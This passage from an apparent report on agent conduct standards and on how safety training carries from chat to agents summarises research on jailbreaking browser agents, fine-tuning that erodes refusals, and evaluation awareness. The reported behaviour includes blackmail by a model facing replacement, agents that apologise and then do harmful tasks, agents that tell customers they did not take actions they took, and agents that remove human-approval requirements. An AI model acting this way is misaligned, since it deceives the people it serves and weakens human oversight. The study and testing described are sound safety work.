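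The rule on side effects now protects third parties somewhat less. It was a root-level rule until October, but OpenAI has moved it to user level, so the user can explicitly waive it. thezvi regrets the change but reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already authorise. That may be right for the employee's own files, but the designer's files are a harder case because the person who waives the protection isn't the one who would bear the loss. The rules on harm and care still apply to the designer's files, but they depend more on the model's interpretation.

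Under another rule about side effects, set at root level, GPT should treat them as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even when the task is described as a simulation or a test. This wording would have covered the summer break-ins by Anthropic's models, which had been told they were in an offline simulation, although OpenAI's rules don't bind those models.

### Anthropic's constitution and the case for judgement

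Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts. The constitution also sets an order of authority, with Anthropic first, then operators (companies that build products on Claude), then users. But it relies more on explaining what Anthropic wants and why, so that the model can work out what to do. A few absolute prohibitions cover the most serious dangers, such as help with weapons capable of mass casualties.

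Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's constitution* that an agent working for long periods without supervision can waste a lot of time waiting for a person. Claude should therefore look for ways to ask a question while continuing to work, or make choices that people can see and reverse. It should take special care with destructive actions, because pausing is usually most worthwhile just before one.

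The table applies both documents to the shared drive. These are readings of the texts, and the models might behave differently.

| Situation | Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| "Old" has no definition | Infer a meaning, state it, and ask before doing anything irreversible | Much the same, weighing the cost of an interruption against the cost of a mistake |
| The IT department forbids deletions in the finance folder | The developer's instruction prevails over the employee's | The operator's instruction prevails, since it plausibly has a legitimate business reason |
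| The employee says to delete the designer's folder without asking | The employee can waive the rule on side effects, but the rules on harm and care remain | Give the employee's wishes weight, but also consider the harm to the designer |
| A file contains instructions for AI tools | Information only, unless the context gives it implicit authority | Information to consider, with no authority of its own |

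Both agents would probably archive the duplicates and ask about the rest. They are most likely to differ on the designer's folder. Readers of the Spec can identify which rule the employee waived and which rules still apply. The constitution makes it clear which considerations matter, but less clear how the model will balance them.

Anthropic argues that nobody can write a rule for every situation. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why Anthropic wants certain behaviour, so that they can apply broad principles in new situations. On the shared drive, a rule to ask before every deletion would make the agent ask 4,000 questions about 4,000 duplicates, and the employee would soon approve them without reading them. An agent that understood why it should ask would ask once about all the duplicates and separately about the designer's folder.

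Askell and Carlsmith also worry that a model could learn a broader, unwanted lesson from a narrow rule. A model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping, and apply that lesson elsewhere. Experiments can test this claim.

Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* acknowledges that rules have advantages, including more predictable behaviour. An auditor can also check whether an agent followed a rule more easily than whether it used good judgement, for example by searching a log for deletions the agent made without asking first. An agent that decides each case on its merits may also be easier for a hurried employee or an attacker to talk into an exception.

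In March 2026 OpenAI explained why its models should follow the chain of command instead of pursuing the company's mission on their own. The argument is persuasive for an agent with access to other people's files. If the agent could act on its own idea of what benefits everyone, the retailer could not know what it had authorised the agent to do, and a mistaken idea might affect every company using the model.

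Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches are converging. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes OpenAI's revision as echoing Anthropic's approach, while thezvi thinks the contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character has, if anything, widened. CNA is right that OpenAI now explains its values so that the model can apply them in unfamiliar situations. But OpenAI kept the levels of authority and removed sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious, which supports thezvi's reading of the structure.

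The constitution has another weakness as a common standard. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany finds it unclear why Anthropic says the document is written mainly for Claude when parts of it seem to address people. To check an agent, outsiders need statements that two people would apply in the same way, and a text for shaping a model's character may not provide them.

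Anthropic has given up its copyright in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), so anyone, including a rival, may copy and adopt it. But even Anthropic doesn't apply it everywhere, and the document mentions models for specialised uses that don't fully fit it.

### Testing a written standard for ambiguity

thezvi complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a way to find the difficult cases automatically. The researchers started with a list of more than 3,000 values that a model might express, such as efficiency or respect for privacy. They paired values and had a language model write requests in which serving one value meant giving up some of the other. They also made versions in which the user already leaned towards one side. This produced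 more than 300,000 scenarios.

They gave the scenarios to twelve models, five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI and one each from Google and xAI. To measure disagreement, they scored each answer on each value from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favours it), then calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores. This ranges from 0, when all the scores are the same, to 3, when half are 0 and half are 6. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios.

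The researchers then compared the OpenAI models' answers with OpenAI's own Spec. Violations were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where the twelve models disagreed strongly. When the researchers examined such cases, they found three kinds of problem in the written standards:

- Some principles contradict each other. For example, a model should assume that users mean well, but it should also refuse requests that could cause serious harm.
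- Some passages are open to more than one interpretation.
- The standards often can't distinguish a good answer from a barely acceptable one, because both comply.

The cleaning request could expose the third problem. One agent might archive the duplicates and send a clear list, while another might do nothing and ask the employee to define "old". Both agents stay within their scope of autonomy and avoid side effects, but the second hardly helps the employee.

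The correlation doesn't prove that unclear wording caused the violations, because a hard dilemma might lead models both to disagree and to break a clear rule. Disagreement among the judges is better evidence of ambiguity. Three language models judged whether the answers complied with the Spec, and they agreed only moderately. If judges with the same text and the same answer reach different verdicts, the text may not settle the case, although a judge can also make a mistake.

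The researchers also found consistent differences between companies' models. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's favoured efficiency. If a shared standard didn't settle these trade-offs, one vendor's cleaning agent might be cautious and another's fast, even though both vendors claimed to follow the standard.

The scenarios were conversations about values and did not involve actions such as deleting files. OpenAI has also revised its Spec several times since the study. The researchers suggest that others could extend the method by starting from safety principles. To test agents, someone could pair "finish the task" with "avoid irreversible changes", give several models a disposable drive, and compare what they delete.

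### AIUC-1

OpenAI and Anthropic each write rules for their own models, so a retailer with agents from both has two documents to consider. AIUC-1 is a standard for agents from any vendor. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. The auditing firm Schellman says a consortium of more than 60 corporate security leaders developed it. arc42's *AIUC-1* notes more sceptically that a single small company drives it.

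AIUC-1 has more than 50 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*, an advertisement for testing software, lists some of them. Under security, a company must detect hostile inputs, filter inputs, prevent outputs from exposing too much, and have outsiders test how well the agent resists attacks. Under reliability, it must restrict unsafe tool calls.

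Certification has several stages, which Schellman describes:

1. Someone compares the company's practices with the standard and identifies the gaps.
2. AIUC works with the company to close them, which may mean writing policies or changing the product.
3. AIUC tests the product under realistic attacks. The tests cover invented answers, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs, among other risks.
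4. An auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard.

Schellman was the first authorised auditor. According to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the British standards company BSI audits operational controls for the scheme, including a company's governance, policies and processes. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and a full audit takes place each year.

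AIUC runs the standard, helps customers meet it and then tests them. Schellman says that it acts only as an independent assessor and doesn't advise the companies it audits. That separation is valuable, but the technical evidence Schellman considers still comes from AIUC, which helped to fix the product.

A certificate applies to a particular company's product and the controls around it, not to every product that uses the same underlying model. If the retailer bought a certified file assistant and then connected it to a payment system, the certification tests might not cover the combination.

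The product can also change between quarterly tests. OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026, introduced GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March and updated that on 16 March. An agent that always used the latest version would have run on three versions within five weeks. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. A quarterly test could easily have missed that version. Companies can reduce the problem by staying on a fixed version and retesting before switching to a new one.

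The number of tests also matters. The advertised software has 209 security tests. If an agent passed each test once, and the tests were a fair sample of real attacks, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1.4% (the 95% upper bound).

### Other rules for every vendor

OWASP, the software security community, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025, a list of risks with advice on reducing them. Three mainly concern what an agent does: an attacker redirects its goal, it misuses a legitimate tool, or it goes rogue. The other seven concern stolen or excessive privileges, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, failures that spread, and people who trust an agent too much.

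The US standards institute, NIST, started its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports standards work by industry, open protocols that let agents communicate, and research on agents' security and identity. A shared way to identify agents would help the retailer see which agent had moved a file and on whose behalf.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) is voluntary guidance for organisations that use agents. It has four parts: limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. To follow it, the retailer might restrict the agent to certain folders and name a manager who is accountable for deletions.

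In May 2026, six national cyber agencies from the United States (two), Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. They advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks and avoid giving agents broad access. On this advice, the cleaning agent should probably start with read-only access and list files for an employee to delete. The agencies count unintended behaviour as a risk, but most of their advice is about what the organisation should do about it.

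### Conduct, controls and duties

The requirements in these documents fall into three groups. Conduct is what the agent itself should do, such as asking before it deletes a file. Controls are limits and checks that other software or people apply, such as a block on deletions. Duties are tasks for the organisation, such as arranging tests or naming someone responsible.

| Document | Conduct | Controls | Duties |
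|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec | Detailed rules on authority, scope and side effects | Few | Some commitments by OpenAI |
| Claude's constitution | Detailed principles, with a few absolute rules | Few | Some commitments by Anthropic |
| AIUC-1 | Mostly results to prevent, such as harmful outputs | Input filters, limits on tool calls, logs | Outside tests, policies, assigned responsibility |
| OWASP's list | Harmful behaviour to prevent | Narrow permissions, isolation, approval steps | Checks on suppliers |
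| NIST's initiative | Little | Identity, security and protocols | Little |
| Singapore's framework | Little | Limits on tools and access, testing, monitoring | Named responsibility, training for users |
| Six agencies' guidance | Little | Narrow access, monitoring, human approval | Gradual adoption, risk assessment |

Conduct appears to be less standardised across vendors than controls or duties. The advertisement for testing software names AIUC-1 requirements for input filtering and limits on tool calls, which are controls, and for outside testing, which is a duty. This sample is biased, because a company that sells security tests will mention requirements it can test. But AIUC-1's other requirements don't appear to specify what an agent should do when a user leaves "old" undefined.

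AIUC-1 still affects conduct indirectly, through testing. An agent that deletes the invoices during a test has made an unsafe tool call, whatever rules its developer wrote, and a buyer may care more about this result than about the wording of the Spec. However, the tester needs some idea of correct behaviour to grade the agent. Without a common rule of conduct, whoever designs the test decides what is correct, so if the agent deleted only the duplicates without asking, one tester might pass it and another might fail it.

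Standardising controls first makes sense because engineers can check a limit in the harness more easily than they can check a model's judgement. The AgentSpec experiments test how well such machine-enforced rules carry over to other deployments. But engineers can't use a block on deletions to tell whether the designer still needs a folder.

A short common rule of conduct may be possible because OpenAI and Anthropic already agree on much of what it would contain. Both want an agent to stay within its assigned task, treat text in files as information unless someone has given it authority, prefer reversible actions and support human oversight. A cross-vendor standard could state these points and attach test cases, including some with difficult answers. It would also need dated versions. OpenAI updated its Spec in September, October and December 2025 and again in August and October 2026, so a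 contract that only required an agent to "follow the Model Spec" would not make clear whether the user could waive the rule on side effects.

### Having a standard and meeting it

By September 2026, OpenAI had had a written rule about an agent's scope for a year. That month, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

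Clearer wording might have helped in borderline cases, but the lack of a rule can't explain the result. OpenAI had a standard, tested a model against something close to it, found that the model fell short, and held back the release. The written rule was still useful because the testers needed a description of authorised behaviour to recognise a breach. However, no instruction to the model could have replaced the organisation's decision to withhold it.

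OpenAI acknowledged the same gap in October. According to CNA, the company said that current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec and that it is exploring new training methods to help them absorb the principles. Experiments on whether safety training for chat carries over to agents show that a model trained on a rule may not follow it in new settings. A company that buys access to an OpenAI model therefore can't assume that the model will behave as the Spec describes.

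The Spec also does not set an acceptable failure rate. "Reliably" could mean in 99% of tasks or in 99.99%. If agents handled 10,000 cleaning requests a day, they would breach their scope 100 times a day at the first rate and once at the second. The harm would also depend on the deployment, since a breach would do much less damage on a drive with daily backups than on one without them.

Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists the 26 October release of GPT-6.1 Terra, another OpenAI model in the same series. The release note does not include how often Terra exceeds its scope. Before giving Terra write access to the shared drive, the retailer would want that figure, measured with a harness and tools like its own.

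## Safety training moved from chat to agents

Developers have mostly taught models to refuse harmful requests in conversation, but the retailer wants its model to work on a shared drive. When a model moves from chat to this kind of work, it may get tools, a different harness, or tasks from a different domain. Any of these changes can alter its behaviour, and many experiments make more than one at once.

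### The same requests in a chat window and a browser

*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 100 harmful requests, both as chatbots and as agents that could operate a web browser. The researchers changed the wording only as much as a browser task required. For example, the chatbot was asked to write an email persuading someone to share their social security number, while the agent was asked to write it to a particular address. Most tasks ran on imitation websites, and the researchers counted every request that a model attempted.

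GPT-4o attempted 12% of the requests as a chatbot and 74% as an agent. GPT-4 Turbo went from 8% to 67%, but Claude 3 Opus only from 2% to 11%. With the same requests and the same harness, running as an agent therefore removed most of the GPT models' refusals but few of Claude 3 Opus's.

An agent's prompt is much longer than a typical chat message because it includes web pages and a history of actions. To test whether length caused the difference, Kumar and colleagues put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens (word fragments) before each chat request. Only Gemini 1.5 attempted more requests when the page was added. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, although a Wikipedia page is a poor imitation of an agent's action history. The researchers also suspect that refusal training contained few browser tasks.

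Some agents apologised, said they couldn't help, and then carried out the task. A test that checked only for an apology would have counted these as refusals.

Other researchers found similar gaps. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Chiang and colleagues found that a web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, while the same model on its own refused them all. Saha and colleagues found that putting a model inside a coding agent made attacks 1.6 times as successful on average.

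### What newer models do

Companies have replaced all the models Kumar and colleagues tested. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) made a similar comparison with four newer OpenAI models. They tested each model alone and in five harnesses built for scientific work, using 50 requests for ways to make a chemical more harmful. They made each request three times and counted a failure if any answer gave harmful help. They also used a program that kept rewording a refused request based on the model's answers.

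| Model | Direct requests: change in failure rate across the five harnesses | Repeated rewording: model alone | Repeated rewording: in the harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 to +70 points | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 to +46 points | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −2 to +18 points | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | −2 to 0 points | 2% | 8–30% |

When asked directly, GPT-6-Luna did no worse in any harness than it did alone. This is the best evidence here that refusals can carry over from chat to agents, though four models are too few to establish a trend. With only 50 requests, each one accounts for two percentage points.

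The model's resistance to repeatedly reworded requests held up less well. Its failure rate on these rose in all five harnesses, so a company that tested only direct requests would have missed the problem. Lee and colleagues don't know which part of a harness is responsible. They ran the rewording test only once because of its cost, and they judged written answers, not actions such as ordering a chemical.

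### Training a model to be a better agent

A company may also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, such as successful web tasks. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small open models on only harmless examples, then gave them harmful web tasks.

| Model | Harmful tasks carried out, before and after | Harmful tasks refused, before and after |
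|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

Hahm and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made the models more harmful and less likely to refuse. On these tasks, Llama did refuse less often after fine-tuning, but GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often.

The remaining tasks, which a model neither refused nor carried out, help to explain this. For Qwen, their share fell from about 83% to 30%. Many of its earlier "safe" results were probably failed attempts, and fine-tuning made it competent enough to succeed. For Llama, the harmful share rose by 38 points, as refusals fell by 24 points and these other outcomes by 14. A developer would need to restore refusals in Llama, but Qwen had few to restore.

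The loss also occurred in a larger model and on coding tasks. After fine-tuning on harmless coding tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash carried out 77.8% of harmful coding tasks, up from 50.2%, and refused 3.2%, down from 19.9%.

The same researchers found a fairly simple remedy, which was to choose the opening words of the model's responses. Starting every response with "I can't" made the fine-tuned Llama refuse all the harmful web tasks, but it also cut its success on ordinary web tasks from 22.4% to 10.3%. The researchers then had another model propose opening sentences, scored each on refusals and useful work, and used the best ones to generate more. These openings raised refusals of harmful web tasks by 68.3% on average and reduced performance on ordinary ones by 1.8%. However, the harness adds the opening sentence, so a company that moved the model to a harness without that sentence would lose the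 protection.

Developers can instead include agent tasks in the safety training. *AgentAlign* (2025) does this with three small models and tests them on both harmful and harmless requests. Both kinds are needed because a model that refuses everything would pass a test of harmful requests alone.

### One model in several harnesses

Comparing a bare model with an agent can't show whether a result from one harness applies in another. To test that, researchers have to keep the model and tasks fixed and change only the harness.

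*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) collected 60,112 scored answers from six models on questions about bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two common harnesses, one that alternates reasoning with actions and one that uses several agents, each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Both drops were within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating results as equivalent, so the average safety score on these questions largely carried over to the two harnesses.

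A third harness, which splits a question between several workers, lowered the average by 7.3 points. It removed the answer options from most of the workers' prompts, turning multiple-choice questions into open ones. Gringras found that this change of format alone could move a score by 5 to 20 points, so part of the apparent loss of safety came from the test. The average also hid opposite effects, since on the same sycophancy questions Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points in this harness and Llama 4 gained 18.8.

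Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested actions instead of answers. In a simulated bank with rules based on EU law, four models handled 156 customer cases in each of five harnesses:

- a pipeline that ran the relevant checks first and gave the model the results;
- a loop in which the model called tools one at a time, with the bank's manual in its prompt;
- the same loop, but with the manual available only through a search tool;
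- the loop with a long, harmless customer history added;
- the loop with a second copy of the model reviewing each message and each action that would change something.

The average share of cases handled correctly ranged only from 87.3% with search to 92.1% with the reviewer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash varied by 1.9 points across the harnesses, while Qwen3.8 Flash Next varied by 11.5 and was the best of the four models with the reviewer but the worst with search. A bank that tested models in only one of these two harnesses could therefore choose the wrong model for the other. Huyut is cautious about this result because the test of whether harnesses affect models differently was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

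The reviewer also made the agents safer without making them less useful. It reduced violations from 9.6% to 6.4%, while how often they failed to do something the rules required stayed at about 1.5%.

An agent can also appear safe because its harness stops it from doing much at all. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, gave agents office files to edit and made harmless requests before an unsafe one. They counted a failure only if the agent put the file into a specified unsafe state. Besides the failure rate, they calculated a "Safe Agency Score":

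*S* = *B* × max(*C* − *U*, 0)

*B* is the share of harmless tasks the agent completed correctly, *C* is the share of harmless requests for which it changed the file, and *U* is the share of unsafe requests for which it made the unsafe change. An agent that does nothing scores zero, and so does one that makes every requested change.

| Model | Harness | Unsafe changes | Safe Agency Score |
|---|---|---|---|
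| GPT-5.3 Codex | The researchers' own | 23.1% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The researchers' own | 20.5% | 45.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 24.4% | 46.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | The researchers' own | 20.6% | 62.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | Hermes | 21.8% | 69.8% |

GPT-5.3 almost stopped editing files in the Codex harness (last column), which may explain why it seems much safer there. More encouragingly, GLM 5.1's rate of unsafe changes stayed between 20.6% and 23.4% in three harnesses, and in Hermes it also became more useful. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was consistent too, but its rate was above 90% in all three harnesses tested.

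Agents with similar average success rates can also fail on different cases. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compares Qwen's own harness with Inspect, a testing harness, on 570 cases. The average success rates were not clearly different, but the outcomes differed on 134 cases, of which 75 succeeded only in Qwen's harness and 59 only in Inspect. These figures measure task success, not safety. If safety failures vary in the same way, a company could match another's overall failure rate and still not reproduce a particular failure from an incident record.

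Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters compared with the model. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), changing the harness altered the same model's rate of successful attacks more than fourfold and changed which model was safest. But in *ActBench* (2026), changing the model made a bigger difference than changing the harness. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, every harness failed in at least 73.7% of malicious runs. Huyut also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which three coding harnesses had nearly identical rates of harmful violations.

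These findings may be compatible, because the result of a comparison depends on which models and harnesses are tested. If researchers test one very weak model and three similar harnesses, the model will appear to matter most. A retailer deciding between two products needs results for those two.

### From one kind of task to another

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) kept the harness fixed and varied the tasks, testing seven models on 356 tasks with real tools on isolated computers. In tasks where the model reached the point of risk, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unsafely 49% of the time and o3-mini 73%.

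The rates depended heavily on the kind of harm. They ranged from 72% to 86% in tasks that could compromise a computer system's security. They were lowest overall for spreading abusive or malicious content, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 27.7%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models specifically to avoid toxic text. That training wouldn't necessarily help an agent judge whether someone has the authority to make a request. In one case, a dismissed employee asked an agent to make a private code repository public, and several models complied.

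Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unsafe in 30% of tasks with a malicious user and 85.7% of tasks with a well-meaning one. In one harmless-looking task, GPT-4o put a secret access key directly into a program's code because that was the easiest way to make the program work. A model trained to recognise harmful requests may have learned little about carrying out harmless ones safely, and most of the retailer's requests will be harmless. Claude Sonnet 4 did much better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with well-meaning users, but worse with malicious ones.

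*Boiling the Frog* shows a similar unevenness in newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsafe changes in 20.5% of cases overall, the lowest rate of nine models, but in 80% of cases involving a loss of human control over AI. In one such case, a user under deadline pressure asks the agent to remove the requirement for human approval from a configuration file. The published rates imply only about ten loss-of-control cases per model, so the 95% interval for Haiku is wide, from roughly 49% to 94%, but even its lower end is well above the overall rate.

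Whether some of these count as failures depends on what the user is entitled to do. A manager may have the authority to change an approval rule, in which case an agent that complies is doing its job. To use the result, the retailer would first have to decide who is allowed to change its rules.

A rule may also fail in a new domain because the model can't work out when it applies. In Huyut's bank, all the agents handled identity checks correctly in every harness, but they handled only 67% to 71% of credit withdrawals correctly, mainly because they miscounted a 14-day limit. The reviewer didn't help, probably because it was the same model and made the same mistake. More training in honesty or caution probably wouldn't help either, but a tool that counts the days might.

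None of these experiments settles Anthropic's argument for teaching models the reasons behind rules. Comparing Claude with GPT doesn't isolate the effect of teaching reasons, because the models differ in many other ways. A fair test would train one copy of a model on rules and another on the reasons for them, then give both agent tasks unlike any in their training. If the second copy asked before deleting a colleague's folder and the first did not, that would directly support Anthropic's argument.

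### Tests and real use

An agent may behave differently if it treats a situation as a test. Kumar and colleagues told agents that they were in a sandbox where they could do anything, then repeated the requests each agent had refused. The overall compliance rate rose from 74% to 94% for GPT-4o and from 25% to 48% for Gemini 1.5, but stayed at 11% for Claude 3 Opus. These rates could not fall, because only refused requests were repeated. The message also combined a claim about the setting with permission to misbehave, so it's unclear which one raised the rates.

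Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) found a difference in the opposite direction. An agent with access to a fictional company's email could blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. Anthropic asked the agent, Claude Opus 4, to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

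Anthropic sorted these runs by what the model wrote and did not assign the belief at random, so something else in the model's reasoning might have led it both to call the situation real and to choose blackmail. Still, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on scores from tests that a model can easily recognise.

The two results suggest different mistakes. An agent may be reckless in a real system if it thinks its actions have no consequences, as may have happened in Anthropic's summer break-ins. If it thinks it is being graded, it may be unusually careful, which would make its test score too good. Bisconti and colleagues tried to avoid the second problem by not mentioning an evaluation in the agent's instructions, but a model might still guess from the tasks that it is being tested.

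### What one failure in 100 runs implies elsewhere

Suppose the retailer's agent fails one of 100 test tasks. The 95% confidence interval for its failure rate on tasks like these is about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the retailer knows only roughly how safe its own agent is. A hospital that plans to use the same model sees the result and expects a failure rate of about 1%.

But only four of the retailer's tasks involved text from strangers, and the failure was one of those four. At the hospital, 40 of every 100 tasks involve messages from patients. Let *w* be the share of tasks with outside text, *p*ₛ the failure rate on those tasks, and *p*ₒ the rate on all others. The overall failure rate is

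*p* = *w* × *p*ₛ + (1 − *w*) × *p*ₒ.

The retailer's test gives estimates of 1/4 for *p*ₛ and 0 for *p*ₒ. With these estimates, the overall rate is 0.04 × 0.25 = 1% for the retailer and 0.40 × 0.25 = 10% for the hospital, even if the agent is equally safe on each type of task in both places.

The 10% estimate is very uncertain because only four of the retailer's 100 runs were relevant to the hospital's main risk. One failure in four tasks is compatible with a true rate between about 0.6% and 81%, so tasks with outside text could cause failures in anywhere from 0.3% to 32% of the hospital's work.

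For the hospital to rely on the retailer's figure, several assumptions would have to hold:

- The tasks come from the same mix, or the retailer publishes results for each type so that the hospital can reweight them.
- The model, harness, tools and permissions are the same, or tests show that the differences don't matter.
- The hospital's agent gets as far into its tasks as the retailer's did.
- Both organisations judge failures in the same way.
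- The agent behaves in real use as it does in tests.

OpenAgentSafety and *Boiling the Frog* contradict the first assumption unless the type of task is taken into account. Huyut's results for Qwen contradict the second unless the harness is also considered.

The third is easy to overlook. Claude Sonnet 4 failed 39.7% of the OpenAgentSafety tasks before it reached anything dangerous. Its 49% unsafe rate covers only the remaining tasks, so it behaved unsafely in about 30% of all tasks (0.603 × 0.49). If a better harness helped it reach the point of risk every time, and nothing else changed, that share would rise to 49%, and the agent would look less safe only because it had become more competent.

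Judgements of failure vary just as much. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had people check a sample of GPT-4o's runs that a language model had judged. The language model marked 35.9% unsafe, and the people marked 71.7%. In 26% of the violations in Huyut's bank, the agent told the customer it had not taken the action it had just taken. If the retailer read only the messages and the hospital read the action logs, the hospital would find more failures in identical behaviour.

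Some results justify a limited prediction. In Huyut's bank, agents had to complete certain checks in order, such as confirming a customer's identity before disclosing anything. Three of the harnesses had no violations of these rules in 144 runs each, so the 95% upper bound on each harness's violation rate is about 2%. A bank with similar rules, one of these four models and a similar harness could reasonably expect its agent to follow the rules. It would have less reason to expect this if the agent had to search for the rules, because the search harness had five violations.

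The retailer's tasks, like the reusable tests that SAFE would publish, would help the hospital more than the retailer's score would. Even if the hospital's agent passed the task that the retailer's agent had failed, the hospital would need many more tasks with outside text before it could estimate its own agent's failure rate.

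## Written rules moved between deployments: the AgentSpec experiments

The hospital can write its own rules to supplement what a model learned in training. It can put them in the prompt, where the model has to interpret them, or in software that checks each action before the harness carries it out. Another organisation can easily copy such rules, but they may not work in its deployment.

### A policy document in the prompt

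*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests how well agents follow a company's policy by simulating customer service at a retailer and an airline. The agent receives the policy as its system prompt, along with tools for reading and changing a database. A second language model plays the customer. The retail policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent has to ask about every item before it calls the exchange tool. The airline policy has more unusual rules, such as baggage allowances that depend on the customer's membership level and cabin.

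GPT-4o, the best model at the time, completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. When the researchers removed the policy from the prompt, its retail score fell only to 56.8%, but its airline score fell to 10.8% from a slightly different baseline of 33.2%. GPT-4o had apparently handled most retail tasks by common sense. A company whose agent behaves well under a written policy should therefore test it on the same tasks without the policy before concluding that the agent follows the policy.

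τ²-bench (2025) added a telecom company to the benchmark, where only the customer can take certain steps. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the maintainers released τ³-bench in March 2026, with corrected tasks, voice conversations and a bank. The table gives τ²-bench scores in per cent from Wizwand's *Agentic Reasoning on TauBench V2* and LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* and *Tau2 Telecom*, which compile other people's results.

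| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 66 | 62.6 | 95 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 56.3 | 62.8 | 64.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.2 | 67.8 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not listed | 91.9 | 99.3 |

Qwen3.5 scores about 30 points higher in telecom than in the other two domains. GPT-OSS-120B is the weakest of the first three models in the airline domain and the strongest in retail. A retailer's good result would therefore be a poor guide for an airline, even if both used the same model.

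The bank is much harder because the agent has to search about 700 linked documents to find the rules. *Learning on the Job* (2026) puts the best published results at around 25%. Putting the right documents directly in the prompt raises this only to about 40%, so finding the rules is just part of the difficulty. Most organisations' rules probably look more like the bank's documents than the retailer's single page.

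*CAST* (2026) describes another extension, τ-trait, which varies the customers' behaviour and includes a telehealth domain. Telehealth is the closest domain to the hospital's work, but it has only 20 tasks, so each task accounts for five percentage points of the score.

Some of the original scores reflect faulty tests. A Princeton University page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, reports known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. *MAD-OPD* (2026) says the current release has more than 75 fixes to airline and retail tasks. Specialists struggled to write unambiguous rules for a fictional airline, so hospitals should expect some difficulty writing theirs.

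The scoring can also miss an agent acting without the customer's confirmation, which is the breach that matters most for deletions. A run succeeds if the database ends in the correct state and the agent has told the customer the required facts. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, against the policy, and still pass. *PolicyGuide* (2026) says that τ²-bench also checks written statements about the outcome, whereas *MAD-OPD* describes only a comparison of databases, so a buyer should ask which checks a score includes.

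### What repeated runs reveal

An average score doesn't show whether an agent will handle the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at a task. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for that task is

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With nine successes in ten runs, pass^8 is 9/45, or 20%. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

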